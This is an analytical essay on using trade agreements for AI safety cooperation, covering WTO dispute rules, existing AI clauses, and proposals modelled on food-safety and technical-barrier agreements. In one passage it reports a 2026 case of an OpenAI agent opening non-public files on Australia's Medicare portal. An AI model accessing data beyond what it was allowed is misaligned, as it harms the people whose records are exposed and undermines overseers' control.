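# Trade agreements as a venue for AI safety cooperation

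## What trade agreements can do and what AI safety cooperation requires

A trade agreement is a treaty in which governments accept rules on trade in goods, services or data. AI safety cooperation is joint action by governments to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the risk of mass harm from people misusing an AI system or losing control of it. The case for using trade agreements for this cooperation rests on their legal strength. They have binding commitments, panels that rule on breaches, and committees that meet for as long as the agreement lasts. Most international AI initiatives have none of these. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of recent proposals for AI treaties, reports that many researchers consider existing efforts insufficient because so many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.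 However, legal strength is useful only if it can make governments do what safety requires.

### Kinds of trade agreement

The agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, have the widest reach. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. Others deal with narrower subjects such as intellectual property and technical rules for products.

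Free trade agreements join smaller groups of countries and usually go further. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), for instance, has a chapter on labour law. By the end of 2022, 116 regional agreements, a third of those in existence, had provisions on digital trade, according to *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a report by WTO staff. Digital economy agreements are newer and cover only digital matters such as data flows, electronic payments and AI. Governments have begun to put AI clauses, mostly non-binding, into both types of agreement. *Trading with Intelligence* also noted that no WTO member had yet brought a dispute about AI, so anyone forecasting how a panel would treat an AI safety rule must infer it from cases about other subjects.

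### How a trade agreement works

Suppose a government has committed to treat imported robots no worse than domestic ones. It then introduces a safety test for robots that run on AI, and foreign manufacturers complain that they cannot pass it. The question is whether the test breaks the government's commitment.

The government may be able to defend its measure under the agreement's general exceptions, which permit measures that would otherwise break the agreement if they serve certain aims. In the GATT, whose text appears in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*, those aims include protecting "human, animal or plant life or health". The measure must be necessary for the aim, and the government may not use it for arbitrary discrimination or as disguised protection of its own industry. The services agreement also has general exceptions, and most modern trade agreements have exceptions similar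 to the GATT's, as the IISD's *Environmental Exceptions* explains. A recent example is ASEAN's *General and Security Exceptions* (2025), a chapter of the amended goods agreement between Southeast Asian states, which follows the GATT's wording almost phrase for phrase.

A security exception gives governments more discretion. Under the GATT version, reprinted in the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), a government may withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. It may also take action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests in circumstances that include war and other emergencies in international relations. Governments disagree about whether WTO panels can review such decisions. In a dispute over Russian restrictions on goods in transit, the United States argued, in a submission quoted in Akin Gump's *The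 Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, that national security is a political matter that WTO panels cannot review. The panel disagreed, and tralac, a trade law centre in South Africa, concluded from the ruling that panels can in principle review such measures.

Most trade friction never reaches a dispute panel. WTO members can raise a "specific trade concern" in a committee, where officials question each other about a rule, often while it is still a draft. Members have used this procedure for rules on cybersecurity, autonomous vehicles and, more recently, AI. If these discussions fail, the exporting country's government can bring a formal complaint. Manufacturers have to work through their own governments because they cannot file complaints themselves, as the US International Trade Administration tells exporters.

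The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* lays down the steps that follow:

1. The two governments consult. If they have not settled within 60 days of the request, the complaining government may ask for a panel, and it gets one unless every member, itself included, agrees to refuse.
2. Three panellists, who are typically trade lawyers or officials, hear both sides and issue a report, normally within six months of their appointment. They may consult technical experts.
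3. The members adopt the report unless they all agree to reject it or one side appeals, and the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear appeals since late 2019.
4. The losing government brings its measure into line. If it needs time, the guideline for an arbitrator is a maximum of 15 months.
5. If it still does not comply, the two sides try to agree on compensation. Failing that, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs on the loser's exports.

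The near-automatic approval of panels and reports dates from the 1990s. According to an archived WTO guide, the older GATT procedure had no fixed timetable, rulings were easier to block and many cases dragged on without a result. The present timetable still takes 26 months without an appeal: 60 days for consultation, nine months from the creation of the panel to the adoption of its report, and 15 months for compliance. In urgent cases, a government may ask for a panel after 20 days and the panel aims to report within three months, but the rules set no shorter deadline for compliance.

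Retaliation must be equivalent to the harm done to the complaining country's trade benefits, so its size would depend on lost commerce and not on how dangerous a government's AI conduct was. It is also temporary, and ends once the losing government withdraws the offending measure. Within those limits the system has a respectable record. An older WTO brochure put compliance with rulings at about 90 per cent, and reported that governments had settled more than half of all disputes without a panel. These are the WTO's own figures, and they cover trade obligations, which mostly require a government to remove or change something it has done.

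### Limits on regulation and minimum duties

Most trade rules limit how restrictively a government may regulate. Under Article 2.2 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, for example, technical rules for products "shall not be more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective", such as national security or human health or safety. A government may require tests of AI-driven robots, but it must be able to show that a milder rule would not have achieved the same protection. A government with no safety rules for robots complies with Article 2.2 without having to justify anything.

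A minimum duty, by contrast, obliges a government to regulate at least to a stated level. The labour chapter of the USMCA, published by Global Affairs Canada as the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, requires each country to "adopt and maintain" certain rights in its law and practice, including the abolition of child labour and the right to bargain collectively, so a government with no such law is in breach. The chapter also forbids a sustained failure to enforce labour law where this affects trade or investment between the parties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026), panels presume such an effect unless the accused government shows otherwise. These duties go through the same dispute procedure as the rest of the agreement, according to an earlier edition of the briefing. Trade agreements can therefore impose minimum duties on subjects well outside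 tariffs.

The difference is fundamental for AI safety because most proponents of cooperation worry mainly about governments that regulate their AI developers too little, and a limit on regulation does not constrain those governments. The exceptions allow a government to protect its people from a dangerous product but do not require it to do so.

### What frontier AI risk is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Scholefield and colleagues divide its dangers into malicious use, such as cyber attacks or help with building biological and chemical weapons, and malfunction, which at the extreme includes people losing control of AI systems. Experts disagree about how likely or near the extreme cases are.

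Fewer people dispute that these risks cross borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it, because people can use AI products from abroad and the effects of misuse and accidents spread across borders. In a small example from 2026, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was nowhere near mass harm, but Australian law alone could not have governed how an American company trains and supervises its agents.

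Broad counts of AI incidents are a poor guide to the scale of the problem. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report with Chinese and British co-leads, counted roughly 400 documented AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. Those totals include privacy, human rights and transparency cases as well as security failures, so they reflect the spread of AI and the attention it gets at least as much as any rise in the risk of catastrophe.

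Competition is the other reason for governments to act together. If one country requires costly precautions and its rivals do not, its developers may fall behind. Ho and colleagues expect this pressure to discourage adequate regulation. A binding agreement could in principle reassure each government that the others are requiring the same precautions.

### Five tasks

AI safety cooperation comes down to five tasks, and each makes its own demands on an institution.

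| Task | What governments do | What they need from an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing | Examine frontier models together or rely on each other's results | Access to the models, skilled testers, agreed methods, protection of secrets |
| Incident notification | Warn each other when an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm | A definition of what to report, a contact point in each country, a channel that works within hours or days |
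| Common standards | Hold developers to the same safety requirements | A technical body that can revise the requirements as models change |
| Verification | Check that other governments and their developers keep their commitments | Inspectors or monitoring tools, and the right to use them in other countries |
| Agreed restraint | Keep certain models from being trained or released | The countries with frontier developers as members, evidence that others are holding back, a fast response to a breach |

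Most of this overlaps with the functions that Ho and colleagues assigned to possible international AI bodies: setting standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. Their list did not include incident notification, but the Medicare case suggests it should have, because the government with the most to lose from an incident may be the last to learn what happened.

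Of the things AI safety cooperation requires, trade agreements come closest to providing common standards. Under the technical barriers agreement, a government that regulates a product must normally base its rule on the relevant international standard if one exists. A rule that follows the standard for a purpose such as safety is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Trade law can therefore give governments a reason to follow a standard written by another body, but only if they have already decided to regulate. These provisions also cover only products, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service.

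Writing the standard is harder. Many proposals would regulate AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for international agreements ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold spread. Some researchers want to revise any threshold every couple of months, but the council that oversees the USMCA's labour chapter meets every two years.

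Trade agreements have a counterpart to shared testing called mutual recognition, in which one country accepts tests or certificates issued in another. The technical barriers agreement encourages this where a government is satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. That condition is difficult to meet for frontier AI, because small changes in the wording of a test can alter a model's results considerably. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Although governments have no agreed certificate to recognise, they can still test models together and compare findings, as the international network of AI safety institutes has begun to do.

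The word "notification" is common in trade law and could mislead readers about what governments must report. WTO members must notify one another of draft technical rules that may significantly affect trade, and have filed more than 160 notifications on cybersecurity and connected devices or robotics. In an emergency, a government may adopt a rule first and notify other members immediately afterwards. In both cases, the government is reporting its own regulation. The procedure does not require it to report that a company on its territory has lost control of an AI agent, and a government that did not want to disclose such an incident could invoke its right to withhold information under the security exception.

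The same exception weakens verification. A WTO panel may seek information from any person or body, and governments "should respond promptly and fully", but the panel has no inspectors. The USMCA labour chapter expressly gives no country the power to enforce labour law on another's territory. It does let two governments in a labour dialogue choose an outside body, such as the International Labour Organization, to verify compliance, and an AI agreement could do the same. Inspectors could look for specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and are needed in large numbers to train a frontier model. Ho and colleagues still expected adequate monitoring between rival powers to be very difficult, though they allowed that safety might prove a shared interest.

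Agreed restraint is the most demanding form of cooperation. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could order a pause in development when the risks are unacceptable. No trade body has comparable authority over a company, and dispute panels may not add to the obligations that governments have accepted. The WTO's staff describe AI research and development as concentrated in a few large economies, above all the United States and China, so a pact without those two would leave out most of the development it was meant to restrain. A government that broke such a pact would gain its advantage immediately, while trade retaliation would come at the end of a 26-month timetable.

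### Four views

There are four main views on how to handle this imperfect fit. The first is that governments should write safety duties into trade agreements, as they did with labour rights, and let panels enforce them. The second is that outside bodies should set the standards and governments should enforce them through market access, so that a developer who fails to meet them loses the right to sell. The third is that AI safety should be kept out of trade rules, which holders of this view expect to restrain careful regulators more than careless ones. The fourth is that governments should negotiate separate trade and AI safety texts in the same talks, so that they can exchange concessions on tariffs or chips for concessions on safety.

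## What existing AI clauses commit governments to

Governments have been putting AI clauses into trade agreements since 2019, so readers can compare the four views with what negotiators have already accepted. Most are best-endeavour clauses, under which a government agrees to try or to cooperate, with no specified result that a panel could enforce. They mainly concern the ethical and responsible use of AI, and four examples from 2019 to 2022 contain nothing about catastrophic risk.

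### How many agreements mention AI

Few trade agreements mention AI, but the counts differ because researchers count different things. *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet* (Kushe and Mugdha, 2025) found 18 that made some provision for it, using a database run by UNESCAP, the United Nations commission for Asia and the Pacific. According to IPS News, the database covers more than 500 trade agreement texts.

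Kushe and Mugdha also write that 2 per cent of all regional trade agreements and digital economy agreements had an explicit AI provision as of October 2025, a figure they attribute to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025). The date is doubtful because the WTO launched the report on 17 September (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, 2025). The report's discussion of fragmented AI regulation does not include the figure, so the 2 per cent rests on Kushe and Mugdha's account.

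The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If the 116 agreements with digital trade provisions in 2022 were a third of the total, there were about 350 agreements. Two per cent of 350 is seven, whereas 18 would be about 5 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the lower figure covers only agreements with a separate AI article. UNESCAP staff used that narrower definition in *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025), published by Global Issues, and counted nine such agreements.

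Khorana and Mahate use a broader definition, which produces a different number. They examined 16 agreements involving 50 countries for "AI-relevant" rules, which cover subjects such as data privacy and cross-border data flows. An agreement could presumably qualify without mentioning AI.

### Four clauses

*How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety* (Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval) identifies the agreement China and Mauritius signed in 2019 as the first to mention AI. The mention is in an article on education in the *Free Trade Agreement between Mauritius and China* (2022). The governments "agree to cooperate" on exchanges of staff, researchers and students, and AI is one of four example subjects, along with the ocean economy, biotechnology and disaster prevention. A government that refused all academic exchange might be in breach, but one that ran exchanges only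 on the ocean economy would not. Neither government could bring a case, because Article 12.4 rules out dispute settlement for the whole cooperation chapter. By contrast, a tribunal can hear a complaint about the treaty's quota for Mauritian sugar entering China, which is 15,000 tonnes in the first year and rises to 50,000 in the eighth.

Australia and Singapore went further in August 2020 with what Kushe and Mugdha describe as the first stand-alone article on AI, Article 31 of the digital economy chapter in the *Australia-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement*. Under the first paragraph, the governments "shall cooperate" by sharing research and industry practices on AI and its governance, promoting responsible use, and encouraging commercial opportunities. Under the third, they "shall endeavour" to collaborate on frameworks for "trusted, safe, and responsible use" and to consider internationally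 recognised principles when developing them.

"Shall cooperate" creates an obligation, and a government that refused all contact on AI could breach it. However, governments need to cooperate only "in accordance with their respective relevant policies", which lets each decide how much it shares. Occasional meetings between officials would probably be enough to comply. A breach of "shall endeavour" would be harder to prove, because the complaining government would have to show that the other had made no genuine attempt.

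Article 31 has no exclusion from dispute settlement. Its chapter is not wholly exempt either, because the agreement provides for disputes about two of the chapter's other articles where they affect financial services. Whether a tribunal could hear a complaint about AI depends on the dispute chapter of the older free trade agreement that this text amends. A separate article would limit what such a complaint could achieve, because neither government has to hand over confidential information if disclosure would harm a company's legitimate commercial interests. A frontier developer could plausibly claim that protection for its unpublished test results or its account of an incident.

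The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), founded by Chile, New Zealand and Singapore, combines weak wording with fairly strong procedures. Under Article 8.2 in the *Text of the DEPA* from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, governments "shall endeavour to promote the adoption" of ethical and governance frameworks for AI. They must also try to consider principles "including explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values". A government that made some effort would comply even if no framework resulted or the framework had no effect on developers.

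DEPA's dispute procedure nevertheless applies to Article 8.2. It excludes only four articles, on equal treatment of digital products, encryption, data transfers and the location of computing facilities. A government can therefore take another to arbitration over AI ethics frameworks but not over data flows. The AI clause probably demands so little that nobody saw a need to exempt it. The procedure may still be somewhat useful before any dispute begins, because one government can ask another for written information on any matter the dispute module covers. It could ask, for example, what the other government had done to promote safe use of AI, and the other would have 20 days to reply or explain the delay.

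New Zealand and the United Kingdom signed their free trade agreement on 28 February 2022, and it took effect on 31 May 2023, according to the UK government's *UK New Zealand Free Trade Agreement* (2023). Its digital chapter, *Digital Trade*, published by New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, covers AI as one of several "emerging technologies", and each government "shall endeavour to develop" governance and policy frameworks for their trusted, safe and responsible use. This is more demanding than DEPA's wording because each government has to work on its own framework, though one that had drafted a voluntary code would probably comply. The two governments also "shall cooperate, as appropriate", and the suggested subjects include ethical use, industry-led standards and algorithmic transparency. Like the Australia-Singapore text, the chapter does not exclude disputes about AI,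 so whether a government can bring one depends on the agreement's separate dispute chapter.

Governments accepted firm duties on other subjects in the same agreements in which they promised only effort on AI. The New Zealand-UK chapter says that each government "shall adopt or maintain measures" against unwanted commercial messages, including a way for recipients to stop them or a requirement that recipients consent. DEPA governments must have laws requiring goods and services to be of satisfactory quality. Australia and Singapore must base their electronic invoicing rules on international frameworks. Kushe and Mugdha attribute the looser AI wording to a lack of precedent or consensus, which is plausible because countries had regulated spam for years before these negotiations, whereas few had any AI law to write into a treaty.

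### Whether the clauses cover catastrophic risk

In the published texts of these four agreements, all negotiated before 2024, the AI provisions do not mention catastrophic risk, mass harm, weapons, loss of control, highly capable models, safety testing or AI incidents. They refer instead to ethics, transparency, fairness, bias and standards. The word "safe" appears in three of the four, always alongside "responsible" and without a definition.

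The commitments also focus more on how people use AI than on how companies develop it. New Zealand and the UK recognise the importance of safe "development and use", but their promise to work on governance frameworks covers only use. This matters for frontier AI because some of the most important precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities, come before anyone outside the company uses it.

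Four texts are too few to establish a claim about every agreement, but the UNESCAP article adds some support by describing features common to all nine agreements with a dedicated AI provision. Each recognises the benefits of AI or emerging technologies, promotes frameworks for ethical and responsible use, and provides for cooperation such as research sharing. Only three, including the New Zealand-UK agreement, specify which international framework governments should follow. They refer either to the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, or to the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative that Canada and France began. Meltzer (2023), in a paper for the Brookings Institution, similarly described the clauses in DEPA and the New Zealand-UK agreement as commitments to cooperation and alignment. These summaries make it unlikely that the remaining agreements contain a safety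 duty, though a single sentence in one of them could still create one.

### The clauses and the five tasks

Some of the wording closest to the five tasks of AI safety cooperation is in other parts of the agreements, such as the articles on cybersecurity or product standards.

| Task | Nearest existing commitment | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing | Australia and Singapore will try to exchange information that helps each accept the other's product test results | Joint tests, access to models, any reference to AI |
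| Incident notification | New Zealand and the UK recognise the importance of dealing swiftly with cybersecurity incidents | A duty to report, a deadline, coverage of other AI incidents |
| Common standards | DEPA governments will try to consider international principles in their AI frameworks | A specific standard, a minimum level of protection |
| Verification | DEPA governments must answer each other's questions about their laws and policies | Inspection of developers, independent evidence |
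| Agreed restraint | None | Any limit on training or releasing a model |

Common standards are the closest match, but even there, under the AI clauses, governments are asked only to consider international principles. This is weaker than the duty in the WTO's technical barriers agreement to base product rules on international standards, so the AI clauses matter mainly for AI services, which that agreement does not cover.

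DEPA's duty to answer questions is firm, and a government could use it to find out whether another had repealed or weakened an AI safety law. This would help with only part of verification, because the answers would come from the government under suspicion and would not show whether its developers followed the rules.

### Agreements since 2024

There is little sign so far that newer agreements cover safety more fully than older ones, so the age of the clauses may not explain why they cover it so little. *Digital Trade* (India's Department of Commerce, 2025), a chapter of the India-UK agreement, defines emerging technology in almost the same words as the New Zealand-UK text. It adds digital twins (computer simulations of physical objects) and specifies that AI includes machine learning. The definition still groups all AI together, from simple software to frontier models. British negotiators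 appear to have kept a template that predates the current concern with frontier AI, at least for the definition.

The stated purposes of recent agreements have not moved towards safety either. The EU-Singapore digital trade agreement, published by the Council of the EU, aims to make digital trade between the parties easier. Australia and Singapore have also cooperated on AI outside their trade agreement. One memorandum between them, published by DFAT, aims to share good practice, open access to markets and talent, support commercialisation and develop ethical frameworks. They signed a new memorandum on AI adoption on 16 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Singapore-Australia Memorandum of Understanding on facilitating AI adoption*.

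In December 2025, Kushe and Mugdha wrote that digital trade chapters do not cover model weights (the trained parameters of an AI system), safety documentation or auditability. They also proposed that future agreements require governments to notify each other of AI safety incidents, which suggests that such duties are not yet common.

The evidence reviewed here on agreements from 2024 to 2026 contains no reference to frontier models, safety testing or AI incidents. But that evidence is thin. It consists of definitions, statements of purpose and commentary, not a comparison of the operative AI articles, and it omits both a recent Korean agreement and the Digital Economy Framework Agreement of the Southeast Asian states. One of the newer texts could therefore contain a safety provision.

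### Why safety is missing

The simplest explanation for the missing duties is timing. Negotiators completed all four earlier agreements before November 2023, when governments held their first summit on the safety of frontier AI, at Bletchley Park in England. The principles available to them were the OECD's from 2019, which explains much of the vocabulary of ethics and transparency. Digital trade rules generally date quickly. *Updating the CPTPP Digital Economy Measures* (Ciuriak, 2025) makes this point about the CPTPP, a large trade agreement with members on both sides of the Pacific, whose electronic commerce chapter was cutting-edge when it began but predates major advances in AI. If timing is the explanation, the missing duties are not evidence that governments considered AI safety in trade talks and rejected it.

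Besides timing, the clauses reflect what trade ministries want from AI policy. DEPA's stated reason for aligning national frameworks is to make AI easier to adopt and use across borders. The WTO's 2025 report similarly warns that differences between national AI rules create unnecessary costs and can give some economies an unfair advantage, and it recommends coordination to make standards more compatible and inclusive. Officials who see the problem this way will want countries to have similar rules, but those rules could all be weak.

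Governments can revise the clauses without negotiating new agreements. New Zealand and the UK committed to reviewing their digital chapter within two years of its entry into force (by the end of May 2025) unless they agreed otherwise. DEPA's joint committee can consider amendments, but it decides by consensus, so one government could stop it from backing a safety duty.

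## The case for writing safety duties into trade agreements

Supporters of binding safety duties see the weak AI clauses in existing trade agreements as a starting point. Governments have already agreed to cover AI in these agreements, and in the same texts they have accepted firm duties on spam and consumer protection. Supporters want the AI clauses to be equally firm and to cover safety.

### Why supporters choose trade agreements

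Kushe and Mugdha consider a global AI treaty improbable because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI from different premises. They also point out that the OECD and UNESCO AI principles have no enforcement mechanism or dispute procedure. A bilateral agreement needs only two governments that already agree. If its rules work, others can copy them, and a wider framework may develop as a result. Kushe and Mugdha therefore see trade agreements as places to experiment with AI rules, not as a replacement for a global system.

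Sutthivana and colleagues at UNESCAP make a similar argument about speed. They regard the WTO as the logical forum, but write that its slow progress has led countries to see smaller agreements as a more immediate solution. Asia-Pacific economies moved first, and in January 2025 they accounted for 14 of the 16 agreements with AI provisions. Sutthivana and colleagues value these agreements as early precedents, but concede that the AI rules are limited in scope and enforceability and that many developing countries lack the expertise to negotiate them. They recommend technical assistance and cooperation between regulators, but do not propose a particular safety duty.

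Two diplomatic statements in 2026 have helped the argument. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), issued in November, states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Both were made outside trade talks, and political statements of this kind do not usually let one government bring a case against another for failing to act. Supporters of trade duties want to add that right.

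### Meltzer's proposals

The most detailed plan is older. Meltzer (2023), in *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, proposed a division of labour. Technical standards bodies and forums such as the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, would develop AI rules, and governments would then write the results into trade agreements. Trade negotiators would not have to work out how to make AI safe, and the other bodies would gain legal force that they lack. Five of his proposals bear on safety:

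- Governments would base their AI regulation on a risk assessment, as the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS agreement) requires for food rules.
- They would use international AI standards as the basis for their own rules, as the WTO's technical barriers agreement (the TBT agreement) requires for products.
- They would recognise each other's AI tests and audits.
- They would adopt the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, as an agreed tool for assessing risk.
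- They would write in the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, published in October 2023.

The G7 code comes closest to a safety duty. It grew out of voluntary promises that large technology companies made at the White House in July 2023, which included publishing their safety procedures and telling governments about emerging risks. Meltzer suggests that trade agreements could make the code's provisions on disclosure and information sharing binding. Trade agreements bind governments, not companies, so each government would have to impose at least those provisions on its own developers. He adds that governments would first need some agreement on what developers must report and in what form.

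However, applying Meltzer's plan to frontier safety goes beyond what he designed it for. His table of risks and matching commitments covers discrimination, security and privacy, misinformation, explainability, the measurement of risk, and copyright. It has no row for catastrophic risk, although his discussion of security mentions models that tell people how to build a bomb. He expressly leaves out the alignment of very capable AI with human goals, national security uses, and related cybersecurity problems.

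He also leaves out China, whose involvement he calls clearly important but beyond the paper's scope. In a later article for the Hinrich Foundation, he suggested that relatively few countries could address the risks from these models, and that cooperation with China might start with discrete issues such as AI in nuclear command systems. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expected the deepest cooperation to come from like-minded allies. An agreement among allies would be easier to negotiate, but it would not bind China, one of the two leading AI powers.

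Brookings discloses that IBM and google.org, Google's charitable arm, support the programme that produced the paper, and that Meta also donates to Brookings. It says the conclusions are the author's own. All three companies develop AI and would probably gain from the lower trade barriers and more uniform rules that Meltzer recommends. His proposals may still be sound, but the funding is a reason to check which of them would constrain developers and which would constrain only regulators.

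### The food safety model

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* gives governments a right to protect health, subject to conditions. Suppose a government wants to restrict imported food because of a contaminant:

1. It looks for an international standard, for example from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards. If its rule conforms to the standard, the agreement treats the rule as necessary to protect health.
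2. If it wants more protection than the standard offers, it can have it, but it needs a risk assessment that takes account of the available scientific evidence.
3. It chooses its own level of protection. The rule then fails if a reasonably available alternative would achieve the same protection with significantly less restriction on trade.
4. If the evidence is insufficient, it may act provisionally on what it has. It must then look for better evidence and review the rule within a reasonable time.
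5. If the rule threatens another country's exports and does not follow an international standard, that country may ask for the reasons and the government must give them. In a dispute over scientific questions, the panel should take advice from experts.

In *Risk Management and the World Trading System*, Victor describes the result as wide latitude for governments to depart from international standards, provided they support their departures with scientific risk assessment.

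Several of these features would suit AI. Evidence about frontier risks is incomplete, and step 4 would let a government require tests without waiting for proof of harm. The agreement refers to Codex and similar bodies without copying their standards, so governments need not amend the treaty when a food standard changes. It also provides for a list where governments state which international standards they apply to imports and why they do not apply others. A similar list for AI could at least show which countries did not require a recognised safety test.

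But as with the WTO's rules for products, the procedure begins only once a government has decided to regulate. The agreement also covers only measures that protect life or health "within the territory of the Member", which usually means the importing country. Frontier AI safety depends more on the country where a company develops the model, and that country's government would have to act partly for the benefit of people elsewhere.

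Meltzer's version, like the original, would discourage excessive restriction. Governments would explain practices that restrict AI more than their chosen level of risk requires. They would remain free to choose that level, so a government that tolerated a high risk of catastrophe would have little to explain.

Turning the SPS model into a minimum duty would require different wording. The SPS agreement requires governments to base any measures they adopt on a risk assessment. A safety article would instead require each government to assess the risks of frontier models developed in its territory and adopt measures that reduce those risks to a stated level. The assessment procedure could stay much the same. The hard part would be agreeing on the level, which the SPS agreement leaves to each government.

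### The technical barriers model

The TBT agreement requires governments to base product rules on international standards unless they consider a standard unsuitable for their purpose. A government that departs from a standard may have to justify doing so.

The duty covers goods but not services, so it probably does not apply to most sales of access to frontier models. Meltzer therefore proposes that free trade agreements and digital economy agreements extend it to AI services, along with the TBT agreement's presumption in favour of governments that follow international standards.

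This would fix the coverage but would still not oblige any government to regulate. A lax rule can depart from a standard as much as a strict one, but exporters have little commercial reason to complain about a rule that is easy to meet. The main effect would be to make rules more alike among governments that already have them. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report that Google.org funded, lists three benefits of consistent rules: easier trade, easier entry for new firms, and less opportunity for companies to shop around for a lenient regulator. The last would help safety only if every country where a developer might settle had adequate rules.

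Meltzer is more concerned that governments could depart from standards too easily. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks to people's fundamental rights, whereas the existing international standard on AI risk management covers how an organisation manages its own risks. The EU could decide that the standard does not serve the EU's purpose and write another. Meltzer would require governments to consult openly and give reasons for such decisions. For safety, the freedom to depart from standards is useful because it protects a strict government when the international standard is weak.

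### Mutual recognition of AI tests

Under Meltzer's proposal for mutual recognition, a testing body in the exporting country could check a product against the importing country's AI rules, and the importing government would accept the result. Governments would also agree on who may conduct audits and what an audit report must contain. He suggests effective audits may need to cover the developer's organisation, the model and its data, and the applications others build on the model. Recognition would save companies the cost of repeated tests, and could also help safety by freeing scarce expert testers to examine more models.

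Under the stronger version in the SPS agreement, an importing government must accept a foreign food safety measure that differs from its own if the exporting government "objectively demonstrates" that the measure gives the protection the importer requires. In return, the exporting government must give the importer reasonable access for inspection and testing. A similar AI agreement would let foreign experts examine a country's safety testing before their own governments relied on it. None of the four AI clauses from 2019 to 2022 provides as much verification.

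However, an exporting country would offer this access to its laboratories only to win recognition, which is valuable only where an importing country requires a test.

### Whether the standards exist

A duty to follow international standards has no effect until there are standards to follow, so the SPS agreement applies its duty only "where they exist". Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, but standards work on the specific dangers of frontier models was still at an early stage in 2026.

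The most advanced international project is a standard for test methods, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore put forward in April 2026 through ISO and the IEC, the leading international standards bodies. It covers benchmarking (scoring a model on set tasks) and red teaming (deliberately trying to make it misbehave). EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced that more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China, would attend the standards meeting. ISO standards typically go through several years of review and voting, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The finished standard would make test results comparable, but it would not determine which results show that a model is too dangerous.

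Other projects are at earlier stages. ISO/IEC's *Standard Framework for Evaluation, Ethical Use, and Interoperability of Large Language Models* (2025), a standard for evaluating large language models, was still a proposal in December 2025. The editor of the Singapore-backed standard also leads a preliminary project on the safety of AI models, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. In the United States, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited participants in June to help write a framework for frontier risks, including cyber and biological threats. That project addresses catastrophic misuse directly, but it is American, so other countries would have to adopt the framework or take it to an international body.

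In January 2026 the European standards body ETSI published what IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) called the first globally applicable cybersecurity standard for AI. It protects AI systems against attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. A developer could meet the standard with a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, so it could mislead a negotiator looking for a safety standard to cite.

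Government testers have moved faster by writing guidance instead of formal standards. The international network of AI safety institutes completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document advises outside evaluators on matters such as choosing benchmarks and drawing out a model's full capabilities. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, the institute said it wanted to develop practices with companies that "could later inform formal technical standards", but it was not seeking to make requirements mandatory.

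Companies' own policies may supply some of the missing content. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares those policies with international risk management standards and lists concrete mechanisms in the policies, such as capability thresholds and triggers for further evaluation. A treaty could turn these into common requirements, but each company has set its own thresholds, so governments would have to choose between them.

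They would also have to decide whose standards count. Meltzer explains that the TBT agreement calls for standards made by consensus in a body open to all WTO members. The ISO/IEC committee appears to meet this test. The safety institutes' network has ten members and does not include China, so its guidance probably does not qualify. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the same trade-off, rating standard-setting by the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety high for responsiveness and expertise but low for legitimacy. A small trade agreement could avoid the TBT test by naming the network's guidance in its text, but this would bind only the countries that joined.

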